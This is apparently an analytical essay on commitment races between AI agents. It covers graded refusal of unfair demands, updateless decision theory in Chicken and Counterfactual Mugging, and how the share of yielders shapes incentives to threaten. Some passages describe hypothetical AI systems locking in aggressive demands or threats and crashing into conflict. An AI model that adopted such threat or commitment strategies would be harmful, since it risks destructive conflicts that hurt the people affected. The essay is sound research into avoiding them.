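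A member of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, raised the same point in a comment on *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them*. The commenter wrote that, at first sight, a threatener and their target face the same decision about whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. Targets might have an advantage, for instance because they can cooperate with one another, but other differences could favour threateners.

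In Chicken, the symmetry leaves no comfortable position. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* imagined an opponent called HawkBot, which always goes straight. Swerving for HawkBot gives other drivers a reason to turn themselves into HawkBots. But a driver who refuses to swerve for HawkBot is more or less a HawkBot already, and two of them crash. (Graded refusal softens this dilemma without removing it, because a driver who swerves 97% of the time still crashes into HawkBot in 3% of games.)

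DiGiovanni explains why one side might commit without first finding out what the other has done, even though finding out may seem like a way to avoid all this. Suppose Alice and Bob bargain through programs, and Bob can look up Alice's on a trusted server before he chooses his own. Alice may reason that if Bob looks, he probably intends to fit his demand to hers, so she can safely ask for more. She therefore has an incentive to add a clause that raises her demand if Bob has looked.

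Suppose Alice's program would ask for $8 of the $10 if Bob looked at it. Bob would then get $2 by looking and giving way. If he commits to demanding $5 without looking, he gets $5 if she asks for $5 or less, and nothing otherwise. Committing without looking is therefore better for him on average if the chance that she asks for $5 or less is above 40%.

Bob might instead write a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two programs' demands are incompatible. Alice then has an incentive to demand more from programs that back down in this way, so Bob may decide not to let his program back down. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes how two AI systems could end up with incompatible demands as a result. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can verify what the other has done until some time later. Each could have made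 its demand conditional on the other's being compatible, but may not have done so for fear that the other would take advantage.

A graded refuser can safely look at Alice's program, because what it sees doesn't make it more willing to accept an unfair demand. But a demander can also keep its demand fixed regardless of what it sees. The responder's refusals then cost them both money without changing the demand.

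DiGiovanni finds a related gap in Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal that each side prepare a descending series of bargains. He agrees that if both sides use this procedure, they avoid outright conflict without rewarding larger demands, but he doubts that both will agree to use it. He imagines an AI system called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much, and is confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use the procedure. It also expects Friendly to demand more once the worst kind of conflict is ruled out, so it declines to use the procedure.

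Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if Clippy opts out. But to check this, Clippy would need to know what Friendly *would* have demanded if it had believed Clippy was opting out. DiGiovanni thinks this promise may be harder to verify than other commitments.

Even a demander that best-responds can only respond to the policy it *expects*. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that the responder uses Yudkowsky's formula for graded refusal and a 5% chance that the responder is a yielder. Asking for $9 earns an average of about $4.97 from the graded refuser and $9 from the yielder, or $5.17 overall, which is more than the $5 it would get from a fair demand. Against a graded refuser, the unfair demand earns only about 3 cents less than the fair one, so even a 1% chance that the responder will yield is enough to make it worthwhile.

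A responder can make this gamble unattractive by refusing more often, but it then loses more money whenever somebody makes an unfair demand anyway. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He wrote that the penalty for unfairness has to be steep enough that a few agents willing to accept exploitative bargains don't tempt everyone else to skew their idea of what is fair. How steep depends on how many such agents the demanders expect to meet, which the responder may not know.

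### Punishing an idea of fairness

Soto extended the objection in the thread under Kokotajlo's essay. Yudkowsky's responder discourages high demands by making them unprofitable. An opponent could discourage the responder's *idea of fairness* in the same way, by checking what the responder considers fair and punishing the responder according to how far that is from the opponent's own view.

Suppose the opponent thinks it deserves $7. It accepts a 7:3 split with any responder that agrees. If a responder insists on an even split, the opponent accepts just under 3/5 of the time and otherwise makes sure that neither gets anything. Insisting on $5 then earns the responder slightly less than $3 on average, so it does best by adopting the opponent's idea of fairness. This is graded refusal with the roles reversed. If graded refusal gives the opponent a good reason to ask for $5, the opponent's policy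 seems to give the responder an equally good reason to settle for $3.

Soto saw a trade-off between trying to shape the other side's incentives and responding to the incentives it has set. Shaping them makes sense for an agent that thinks its opponent's policy is one level less sophisticated than its own, and responding makes sense if it thinks the opponent's policy is one level more sophisticated. He wasn't convinced that all superintelligences would resolve this trade-off in similar enough ways to avoid conflict, because their choices would depend on their early beliefs.

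Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would play a game in which whoever picks the higher level of sophistication gets $9. He expected sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that gives an opponent no reason to try to be more sophisticated than they are, and he thought two agents that had both reached some minimum level would not be tempted to outdo each other. If an opponent was stupid enough to compete over levels, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level it picked.

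Soto agreed that most superintelligences wouldn't literally compete over levels, which he had meant only as an illustration. He also accepted that a superintelligence could follow Yudkowsky's policy, and that perhaps most would, but he was asking why this was *likely*. He argued that the principle of not rewarding an opponent for being more sophisticated is itself an idea of fairness, applied to ways of bargaining instead of sums of money, and that other agents might not share it. A young superintelligence has a reason to be stubborn if it believes that most others are simulating it and best-responding to what they find. As for the opponent's bad luck, Soto replied that it also "sucks to be me who lost the $1".

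As with the $5 standard, Yudkowsky's answer explains why agents might keep to his principle, but not how they would all come to follow it. His response to stubborn opponents, refusing anything less than $9, has the same limitation. It can influence only an opponent that can still learn from it, and if two agents each mistook the other for a player of the levels game, both would hold out for $9.

### Two sincere refusers

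So far, the side that refuses to adapt has been a demander that wants as much as it can get. But conflict can also arise when both sides practise graded refusal in good faith and disagree about what is fair.

If the demander thinks it is due $6 of the $10 and the responder thinks $5 is fair, they lose a sixth of the money on average, which is a small amount to give up for protection against exploitation. The loss grows quickly if each side's idea of fairness favours itself. If each thinks it is due $7, the responder considers $3 fair for the demander and accepts a demand for $7 with a probability just under 3/7, so they lose 57% of the money on average.

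| Each side thinks its own due is | Responder accepts (just under) | Demander expects (just under) | Responder expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 100% (always) | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0% |
| $5.50 | 82% | $4.50 | $3.68 | 18% |
| $6.00 | 67% | $4.00 | $2.67 | 33% |
| $7.00 | 43% | $3.00 | $1.29 | 57% |
| $8.00 | 25% | $2.00 | $0.50 | 75% |

Either side could prevent the loss by giving way. In the $7 case, the responder could get $3 by accepting. The demander would do very slightly better by asking for only $3, which the responder would always accept. But the demander's claim would then depend on the responder's idea of fairness, leaving it with no defence against responders with exaggerated ideas of what they deserve.

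In a 2013 essay, Yudkowsky argues that these losses give agents a reason to be fair. An agent that adopts a more self-serving idea of fairness does worse against any opponent whose strategy is fixed, and one that adopts a more generous idea does worse against opponents who might exploit it. So everyone has an incentive to keep to what he calls the "Galactic Schelling Point". (A Schelling point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.) He added in the comments that two agents with exploitative ideas of fairness would destroy huge amounts of value if they met, so a population of such agents would not be very stable.

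This argument works best if there is one obvious fair point to begin with. When two strangers divide $10, an even split is probably that point. But where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ, as they do if Ben can use only half the money, each side can reasonably argue for the one that favours it. An agent also loses by moving *towards* fairness if its opponents expect it to keep its old standard and have fixed their policies accordingly.

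Agents that met repeatedly might learn to agree. In the story that made graded refusal better known, the children are told that they will keep playing until they converge on a shared idea of fairness and reject fewer offers. A commenter on Samin's essay asked whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness when others often reject its offers, since revising might make it exploitable again. The commenter suspected that without such revision, graded refusal could be almost as wasteful in complicated real situations as never giving in. Samin answered that revising makes sense for children playing with other children, but that adults dealing with aliens probably shouldn't do it, and certainly not towards anything lopsided. If he is right, agents that know the least about each other's standards should also be the most reluctant to revise their own after a rejection.

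People already have this problem. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay had seen groups permanently stop cooperating because they were coordinating on slightly different principles. Some of these people had been trying to apply the ideas about rational agents that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had developed.

DiGiovanni thinks that some pressures favour fair demands. A wider range of agents will accept them, so they are generally less risky, and evolution tends to favour creatures that care about fairness for its own sake. He therefore doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. But AI systems could have values very different from those that evolution produced, and some may consider the chance to exploit others worth the risk. So he is less interested in finding more attractive definitions of fairness than in dealing with agents that have an incentive to reject every fair bargain.

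### A rule against being exploited

Kokotajlo proposes an agent that maximises expected utility but also follows a rule against being exploited. An adversary might simulate this agent in detail to find gaps in the rule. The agent could respond by counting any bargain found this way as exploitation, which would leave it vulnerable only to adversaries whose simulations it didn't know about. It could also revise its idea of exploitation through moral reasoning, as long as it applied the existing rule to that reasoning to avoid creating a loophole.

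DiGiovanni wasn't convinced that this would work robustly. The rule protects the agent if would-be exploiters best-respond to it, but they may have committed without taking it into account. They could also reason, as the agent does, that compromising to avoid conflict reduces their bargaining power, and adopt their own rule against being *fair*. They might even avoid updating their beliefs about the agent for fear of weakening their position.

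Kokotajlo replied that exploitation has to benefit the exploiter. Nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them. An opponent might still do terrible things to such an agent and make it very unhappy, but that wouldn't be exploitation. So the rule does what he claimed even if opponents don't adapt. He added that an agent concerned only with consequences should adopt the rule only if it expects to meet few opponents that have already committed to hurting those who don't surrender. If there are many, every way of resisting exploitation might do the agent more harm than good.

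DiGiovanni said he and Kokotajlo basically agreed. It is almost trivially true that an agent that never concedes to bullies can't be exploited by them, and the hard part is avoiding the damage they do when it refuses. He also thought commitments to do such damage would probably be rare, because they would attract only agents with extreme values and little to lose. Kokotajlo likewise suspected that several differences between fair and aggressive agents favour the fair ones. But he was far from confident that these differences were enough to remove the problem, and said he would have stopped prioritising it if he were.

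They also agreed on leaving the choice of particular bargaining strategies to smarter AI systems. DiGiovanni wanted people to focus on setting up fallbacks that limit the damage from incompatible demands. Kokotajlo thought AI systems could postpone the question too, by first finding bargaining strategies with good properties and only then thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to. He remained optimistic overall and expected societies of AI systems to be very good at cooperating.

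DiGiovanni later warned against explaining what agents will do by saying that they don't want to be exploited. That doesn't mean refusing has better expected consequences than giving way. An agent with a strict rule against exploitation may refuse even when a compromise would be the better choice given the likely responses.

### Was the agent that met disaster foolish?

Samin thinks that it isn't rational to threaten an agent that uses graded refusal. In a comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni replied that this is true ex post, if the threatener knows the agent's policy, but that the threatener might have expected a different policy when it committed itself. The demander that was 95% sure of meeting a graded refuser had accurate beliefs about its opponent, yet its demand for $9 was a good bet. If the responder is a graded refuser, they both get nothing almost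 half the time.

Whether the bet was foolish depends on whether the belief behind it was reasonable. DiGiovanni argues that the available evidence often leaves room for several reasonable beliefs. Alice may have seen many of Bob's earlier decisions, but he made them at lower stakes and against other opponents, and he may since have changed his mind about how people bargain. It isn't clear how she should extrapolate from them. DiGiovanni argues only that rationality doesn't guarantee that the parties will avoid a costly conflict. He rejects both the claim that incompatible demands are inevitable and the claim that risking such a conflict is rational.

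Some agents that meet disaster are foolish. An agent that never intends to yield but is certain its opponent will has overlooked that the opponent can reason the same way. Others commit before they know what kinds of opponents they might face. *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that early AI systems could make catastrophic commitments because they failed to imagine some of the attitudes to fairness their opponents might hold. Kokotajlo's two systems that went to war over rival definitions of bullying seem to have made this mistake. Each could have learned that other respectable definitions existed without learning anything about what the other system had done.

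Yudkowsky's description fits these agents well, but not an agent that considered the possible opponents, formed a reasonable estimate and lost a gamble that was worth taking at the time. More information about its opponent might have saved that agent, but it could have had good reason not to look, because an opponent that expected it to give way after looking would have asked for more.

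## Whether updateless agents avoid the race

An updateless agent seems able to learn what its opponent has done without weakening its own position. It follows the policy that looked best given its earlier beliefs, so it can still refuse to give way.

### Counterfactual Mugging

In the standard thought experiment, someone who reliably predicts your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100 and offer nothing in return. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 after heads. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed heads, when they ask you for the money.

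Paying now would just lose you $100, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. But if you could have bound yourself before the toss, both would have recommended committing to pay, because that commitment is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes the original version, where the prize is $10,000 and being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. An updateless agent pays without having bound itself, because it follows the policy that was best according to its beliefs before the toss, and that policy includes paying.

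Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this a general rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that to act as you would ideally have committed to act, you have to choose a rule for acting instead of a single act, and evaluate that rule without taking your observations into account. The rule can still mention observations. An updateless agent can push a red button when it sees a red light and a blue button when it sees a blue one, but it doesn't use the colour of the light to reconsider which rule is best.

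The best rule therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs, or prior. Commenters on Nesov's essay imagined a second being that rewards people who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, and the second's reward is also $1,000. A policy of paying is then better only if the chance of meeting the second is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent uses its original estimate of this chance even when the first being is standing in front of it.

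### Learning by thinking

So far the agent has been uncertain only about a coin. Real agents are also uncertain about mathematics, because they can't do every calculation. Oesterheld and Demski (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent knows every relevant mathematical fact, which is unrealistic when it bets on remote digits of pi. The assumption also leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings can contain descriptions of the agent itself, as they can in a game, where players predict one another.

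Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that a long enough calculation would remove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one way to handle it, called logical induction. An algorithm treats mathematical statements like shares on a stock market, uses their prices as probabilities, and adjusts the prices as it finds more proofs. One of the statements could be that a particular opponent's program will cooperate.

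An agent can learn about an opponent's move without observing anything. Soto notes in his 2024 essay that guessing what an opponent might do is already a very coarse simulation of them. Even thinking about the game's basic incentives can be informative. A driver in Chicken who works out that the other car will go straight is in much the same position as one who has seen that its steering wheel is gone.

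Soto applies this to updatelessness by replacing the coin in Counterfactual Mugging with the trillionth digit of pi, where even counts as heads. Committing to pay is worth $450 if you don't know the digit, but −$100 if you have worked out that it is even. An agent that expects to play this game therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit, unless it can be updateless about its own calculations as well as about what it sees.

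### Why an updateless agent might not need to hurry

A commitment protects an agent from its later willingness to give in. An updateless agent has no such willingness, so it seems not to need early commitments. It could spend years learning about its opponent and then do whatever it would have committed to at the start.

Yudkowsky defended this view in a comment on Soto's essay. He wrote that an updateless mind learns by reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, and he rejected the description of updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a fear of information. In his view, such a mind needs to stay ignorant only if another agent punishes it specifically for knowing something, and he thought that agent would lose by doing so. He had similarly argued in 2009 that a rational agent shouldn't regret having more knowledge, because it can always use the strategy it would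 have used with less. He added that if both players want to move logically first, that is a strong argument that neither will.

Another commenter on Soto's essay couldn't see how updateless agents could race. The commenter argued that an agent that takes time to calculate its decision is only discovering what the decision was always going to be, so neither agent decides before the other. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result while it is still reasoning, and each may believe that its reasoning affects the other's. For example, an agent that expects the other to simulate it and choose the best response has a reason to be aggressive.

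DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness may help an agent avoid commitments that are foolish even ex ante because they ignore information that wouldn't have weakened its bargaining position. This requires the agent to be able to act updatelessly at the critical moment and to convince others that it will. DiGiovanni considers these big assumptions, and he thinks the more fundamental problem arises when *both* agents are updateless.

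### Two agents that both want to decide first

An updateless agent has an advantage over opponents that update. Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), observes that a UDT driver in Chicken can bully an updating driver or refuse to be bullied, and the updating driver has to adapt. But two UDT drivers have to decide at the same time, without using what they could learn about each other. Demski compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking.

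Demski describes a UDT agent as always trying to win a "most meta" competition. It tries to settle how to use information before looking at any, to announce its binding commitments before anyone else can, and to understand how everyone else's behaviour depends on its own. If two such agents meet, each tries to be the first to decide how to decide first, and Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

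The two aims also conflict. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an act, because a policy has to cover every situation that might come up. But for other agents to take the policy into account, the agent has to settle on it early, which leaves less time to think, and make it simple enough to predict.

The agents also cannot solve this by all reasoning from behind a "veil of ignorance", setting aside what they know about their own positions. Demski asks how they could all step behind the *same* veil. One agent can coordinate with its past and future selves because they share a prior. Different agents often have similar beliefs because they have learned about the same world, but they would have to set that learning aside to step behind the veil.

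Soto describes the problem as a trade-off between learning and keeping strategic influence. A driver whose move depends on what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but the other driver can then control her move. If she ignores what the other driver does, she keeps her influence but risks crashing. She can't escape this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything she has learned, the other driver can influence it, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless.

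In reply to Yudkowsky, Soto agreed that updateless agents don't have to avoid information, and said he had exaggerated in describing them as scared of it. They instead decide in advance whether their actions will depend on it. But no rule for making that decision works for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that conflict. Soto gave less than even odds that most superintelligences would adopt the same degree of updatelessness.

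DiGiovanni argues that two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are in effect back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has reason to go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and they may not share a prior. In the commitment stage of Chicken, for example, committing is better if the other driver commits with probability below 1/34. If each driver thinks the other's probability is below that, both commit and they crash.

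An updateless driver can commit without throwing away the wheel, by adopting a policy of going straight whatever it learns. The alternative is a flexible policy, under which it swerves if the other driver is going straight and otherwise relies on the coin toss. Suppose each driver's prior gives a 2% chance that the other is committed. Commitment is then worth 5 − 105 × 0.02 = 2.9, compared with 2 − 3 × 0.02 = 1.94 for flexibility, so both drivers commit and get −100.

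Each driver may even learn, in time to avoid the crash, that the other is going straight. A CDT driver would then swerve, but an updateless driver keeps going, because that was the best policy by its prior. Yudkowsky is right that learning this doesn't harm the updateless driver, but it doesn't help either. If both priors had been 4%, both drivers would have stayed flexible and got 2 each. If one had been 2% and the other 4%, the driver with the 2% prior would have gone straight and the other would have swerved.

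A driver could try an exception like the one for rocks, and swerve only for opponents who would go straight whatever she did. If these are the 2%, and everyone else gives way to her, the policy is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1 = 4.88. But if both drivers adopt it, neither is such an opponent, because each would swerve for one. So both go straight and crash.

These drivers aren't narrow consequentialists, because they don't give way to a commitment they know about. So agents outside the class Kokotajlo named can also end up in the kind of disaster he described. He was aware of this, and explained in the thread under his essay that updateless agents are bullies towards anyone they expect to simulate them later and give in. They are also cowards towards any demands that, at the time they became updateless, they believed others had already committed to. When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness,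 he resolved to be updateless himself, but he was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything.

Soto compares a strongly updateless policy to a risky bet on the prior. Gamblers who limit their stakes tend to last longer than those who maximise their expected wealth, and agents that update may similarly outlast those that don't. But agents that update may lose most of their resources to exploitation, and he doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

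### Acting as if one chose first

Philosophers had noticed the danger earlier. McClennen, who distinguished resolute from sophisticated choosers, argued that the standard assumptions of game theory would justify a ridiculous rule, under which a player judges each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent foresaw it and gave the best response. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, denied that game theory justifies this rule but agreed that the rule is defective. The rule makes players act as if they were choosing first when they aren't.

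In Chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other driver responds optimally, while a driver who swerves gets −1. Under the rule, both drivers therefore go straight and, as Gibbard notes, die in a head-on crash.

Gibbard traces the mistake to two meanings of "if". Suppose someone has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. She is slow at arithmetic but always gets it right. She can truthfully think, "If I'm going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." But marking $130 wouldn't make the total $130, and choosing that answer because it is larger would be wishful thinking.

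A driver can make the same mistake. If she trusts her opponent to work out what a rational driver would do, she can think, "If I'm going to go straight, he expects me to." It doesn't follow that if she *were* to go straight, he would have expected it and would swerve.

Defenders of UDT can answer that this does follow in some cases. If the opponent accurately simulates the driver before choosing, he expects her to go straight, and she gets 5 by doing so. But if he has fixed his policy without regard to hers, Gibbard's warning applies in full.

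### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One commenter on Soto's essay proposed an agent that is updateless about what it observes but takes into account everything it calculates. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so the commenter expected commitment races to end reasonably. It would pay in the original Counterfactual Mugging, but not in the version with pi if it had calculated that the digit was even. The commenter was willing to accept that loss because such cases seemed rare.

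However, an opponent can exploit an agent's calculations too, as an exchange in the comments under Demski's essay shows. One commenter described a version of UDT that tries to prove how much it would get from each option, then picks the option with the best guaranteed result. Another asked how a person should play Chicken against such a program if it has enough computing power to simulate the person's decisions. The second commenter would go straight, expecting the program to foresee this and swerve. The first agreed that this would happen, assuming the program's proof system is consistent. So the weaker reasoner wins, the same result Yudkowsky found so odd in the Ultimatum game.

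Soto raised two other objections. Philosophers such as W. V. Quine have doubted that there is a sharp distinction between what we know by reasoning and what we know by observation, although Soto wasn't sure this would matter in practice. He was more worried that other agents might not respect the distinction. If he were very sure that everyone else would give up the advantages of ignoring calculations, he would do the same, but some agents might commit before they had learned enough to agree on this.

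The alternative is to be updateless about calculations as well. An agent then has to fix its policy before it has thought much, when its beliefs may be poor. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* notes that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. An agent would at least need to know how bad its early beliefs were, so that it could choose a policy of thinking for longer.

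In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski had already asked whether an agent could get past these chaotic early beliefs in a principled way without learning things it should be updateless about. Soto and Demski later built a framework that uses logical induction, but it leaves open which information to update on. Wei Dai listed the problem among the unsolved puzzles in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023).

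Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations but not about calculations, though he was uncomfortable treating the two differently. Kokotajlo found it plausible that being updateless about observations alone would at least reduce the problem. But he expected agents would still race in their reasoning, because no real agent can think of everything at once.

### Revising the prior

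*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of some important possibility. When an open-minded agent later thinks of such a possibility, it works out what its prior should have been had it known of the possibility from the start, then follows the policy that is best under that revised prior. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan.

The essay's example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first, after foreseeing exactly how she will react to each move. Alice assumes the predictor best-responds to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting it to swerve. When the predictor goes straight instead, it now occurs to her that there may be "crazy" predictors that go straight regardless of her policy.

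Let *c* be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned to meeting a crazy predictor. With the payoffs used so far, sticking to her plan is worth 5 − 105*c* under this revised prior. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then go straight. Swerving is therefore better if *c* is above 2/35, or about 6%. If *c* is 10%, for example, sticking to the plan is worth −5.5, so an open-minded Alice swerves. A closed-minded Alice still follows her plan and crashes into the crazy predictor.

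But a normal predictor can take advantage of this. It foresees that going straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight and gets 5. The same predictor would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice, and she would have got 5. The essay shows that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. The essay favors following the best policy.

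Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the race starts again. If agents revise their priors when they see surprising behaviour, others have a reason to commit to "crazy" strategies so that the revised priors account for them. A co-author replied that Alice would also have swerved if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, so being open-minded leaves her no worse off than being fully aware. Kokotajlo asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats would also have planned to give in if they had known the threats were coming.

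He did think an open-minded agent might be harder to influence than one that updates on everything, because behaviour the open-minded agent has already considered doesn't change its revised prior. Open-mindedness also removes one reason to avoid thinking, because the agent can benefit from possibilities it discovers late.

Open-mindedness doesn't help the two drivers who each gave the other a 2% chance of committing, though. Both had considered the possibility and judged it unlikely, so seeing it happen gives them no reason to revise their priors. DiGiovanni similarly argues that open-mindedness can help an agent that never considered some other impartial way of dividing things, but doesn't remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demands.

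### Whether thinking less pays

If the agent that moves logically first has the advantage, a more powerful agent might try to win by thinking less. This incentive exists only in some games, such as Chicken, where an agent that others know can't think much can seem to be in a strong position. In rock-paper-scissors, it helps to predict the opponent's move, and commenters in a 2009 discussion of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory gave warfare as another case where prediction helps.

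Yudkowsky remarked in that discussion that an agent can always use less computing power than it has. Wei Dai replied that this might not help an agent that follows timeless decision theory. Its decision to think less might be correlated with its opponent's, in which case neither would gain an advantage. The opponent might also be unable to simulate the agent and so distrust it.

Even a weak correlation could stop a race if a crash is bad enough. Suppose a driver believes that the other will commit with probability 10% if she commits, but only 1% if she waits. Committing is worth 5 − 105 × 0.1 = −5.5, and waiting is worth 2 − 3 × 0.01 = 1.97. She should wait if she treats her choice as evidence about the other's, as EDT and timeless decision theory allow. In the milder game, where a crash is worth −2 to each driver, committing is worth 5 − 7 × 0.1 = 4.3, so she should still commit unless she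 raises her 10% estimate above 43%.

When Kokotajlo's essay appeared in 2019, Dai mentioned this idea as a possible way out of a race to think as little as possible. But he thought it would be "a really hairy thing" to decide on this basis how long an AI system should think before making commitments. He preferred to have AI systems work out such questions themselves.

The correlation also doesn't protect an agent from an opponent that really can't think much, because that opponent hasn't *decided* to think less. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that such opponents would win. He thought computing power was a distraction, since his theory needs very little of it in simple problems, and that agents should refuse most threats wherever they come from. But he allowed that minds produced by evolution might move logically first through crazy reasoning, such as throwing out the steering wheel without caring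 what the opponent has decided.

An agent that relies on the correlation between its decision and the other agent's also has to estimate how strong that correlation is. It could improve its estimate by studying how the other agent reasons, but it would also learn what the other is likely to do. If it is afraid to learn that, it has to guess from its prior how similar they are, and two agents that both guess too low can still crash.

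## How the mix of agents changes the incentive to commit

An agent that can't safely study its opponent may still know roughly what opponents are like in general. Whether it gains from an aggressive commitment depends largely on how many opponents are yielders, who accept any demand that leaves them better off than conflict would.

### How many yielders make a demand worthwhile

Suppose a share *x* of responders are yielders. The rest are refusers, who accept a demand for *D* with probability *p*. A demander that can't tell them apart gets *D* from each yielder and *pD* on average from each refuser. The demand therefore beats asking for the fair share *F* if

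*xD* + (1 − *x*)*pD* > *F*.

If $5 of the $10 is fair and refusers never accept a demand for $9, making that demand earns more on average than asking for $5 only when more than 5/9 of responders (56%) are yielders. The threshold is much lower if refusers accept just often enough to leave the demander with $4.90 on average. Compared with asking for $5, the demander then loses 10 cents on each refuser and gains $4 on each yielder. One yielder for every 40 refusers is enough to break even, so the demand earns more once yielders make up more than 1/41 of responders, or about 2.4%.

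| Refusers accept $9 | Demander expects from a refuser | Demand pays if yielders exceed | Refuser expects when facing the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | $4.90 | 2.4% | $0.54 |
| 50% | $4.50 | 11% | $0.50 |
| 40% | $3.60 | 26% | $0.40 |
| 20% | $1.80 | 44% | $0.20 |
| Never | $0 | 56% | $0 |

Only the overall acceptance rate matters to the demander. Asking for $9 pays if responders as a whole accept more than 5/9 of the time, whether some of them always accept or many sometimes do.

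If refusers leave the demander with $4.90 however much it demands, larger demands are also more tempting. A demand for $6 gains $1 from each yielder, so it pays only if more than 9% of agents yield. A demand for $9.99 pays if more than 2% do.

The contrast is sharper in Chicken, where a committed driver gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 in a crash, while the coin toss gives 2. If refusers never swerve, committing beats the coin toss only when more than 97% of drivers are yielders. If refusers swerve 97% of the time, a committed driver gets an average of 1.85 against them, and committing beats the coin toss once more than 5% of drivers are yielders.

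Mild refusal therefore deters demands only where yielders are rare. A refuser that knows the share of yielders, *x*, can compensate by accepting less often. To deter a demand for *D*, it must keep its acceptance rate below (*F*/*D* − *x*)/(1 − *x*). With no yielders, this limit is *F*/*D*, which is 83% for a $6 demand and 56% for a $9 demand. The limits fall to 76% and 37% if 30% of responders are yielders, and to 67% and 11% if half are. Once yielders exceed 5/9 of responders, refusers can't deter the $9 demand even by always refusing it.

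Refusing more often loses more money whenever someone makes the demand anyway. A refuser that allows for 30% of agents yielding loses an extra 29 cents or so on average for each $6 demand it faces, and 19 cents for each $9 demand. That is a fairly small loss for the protection it gets, but the demander loses more, and some demanders sincerely believe that $6 is fair. When the refuser faces one of them, the average share of the money lost rises from 17% to 24%.

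Yudkowsky had this problem in mind when he called for steep penalties in 2013. Another commenter under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* noted that a harsher penalty gives others a stronger incentive to accept your idea of fairness. But if the other side sincerely holds a different one, both of you would do better with a lenient penalty.

Neither comment explains how a refuser should find out how many yielders there are. If it guesses too low, it invites demands it could have deterred, and if it guesses too high, it wastes money on honest disagreements. The demander's belief about the share of yielders also matters more than the share itself. A demander that wrongly thinks 60% of responders are yielders will ask for $9 even if nobody would accept.

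### Yielders benefit from other agents' refusals

The share of yielders can also change over time, as agents learn, copy each other or modify themselves. Suppose again that demanders can't tell responders apart. While yielders are rare, demanders ask everyone for $5, so yielders get $5 too. If a demander occasionally asks for $9 by mistake, a yielder gets $1, a graded refuser gets about 54 cents on average, and a responder that always refuses such demands gets nothing. Yielders therefore do at least as well as refusers and sometimes better, so if agents imitate whoever earns most, yielders can multiply until demanding $9 earns more than demanding $5.

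Tore Ellingsen studied the evolution of bargaining in 1997 by setting obstinate bargainers, whose demands don't depend on the opponent, against responsive ones, who adapt. A simple example shows how such a population can develop. Pairs of agents divide $10, and there are three types:

- Greedy agents always insist on $9.
- Fair agents always insist on $5.
- Responsive agents take whatever an insistent opponent leaves, and split the money equally with each other.

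Incompatible demands leave both sides with nothing. If there are hardly any greedy agents, all the others get about $5. A greedy newcomer gets $9 from each responsive agent and nothing from each fair one, so it does better than the others only if more than 5/9 of the population is responsive. Below that level greedy agents die out, but the share of responsive agents can still grow, because they do as well as the fair ones.

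If the responsive share rises above 5/9 by chance, greedy agents spread. Responsive agents then do better than fair ones, because they get $1 from each greedy agent while fair agents get nothing, and the fair agents gradually disappear. The population settles at 80% greedy and 20% responsive. In 64% of games, two greedy agents meet and both get nothing. Agents of both types earn $1.80 per game on average. A few fair agents entering this population would earn only about $1 per game, so they couldn't restore the old state.

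If fair agents used mild graded refusal instead, so that a greedy agent got $4.90 from them on average, greedy agents could spread once the responsive share passed 2.4%. Under strict refusal, the responsive share could drift much higher by chance before greedy agents could spread. But while greedy demands are only occasional mistakes, strict refusers lose the full $1 on each one and graded refusers lose only 46 cents, so strict refusers decline faster.

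This changes if demanders can tell refusers from yielders. They then ask refusers for $5 and yielders for $9, so refusers keep $5 and yielders keep $1. Refusers can do as well as yielders even if only some demanders recognise them. If all the others ask for $9, a graded refuser needs about one demander in ten to foresee its policy, and a responder that never accepts $9 needs one in five.

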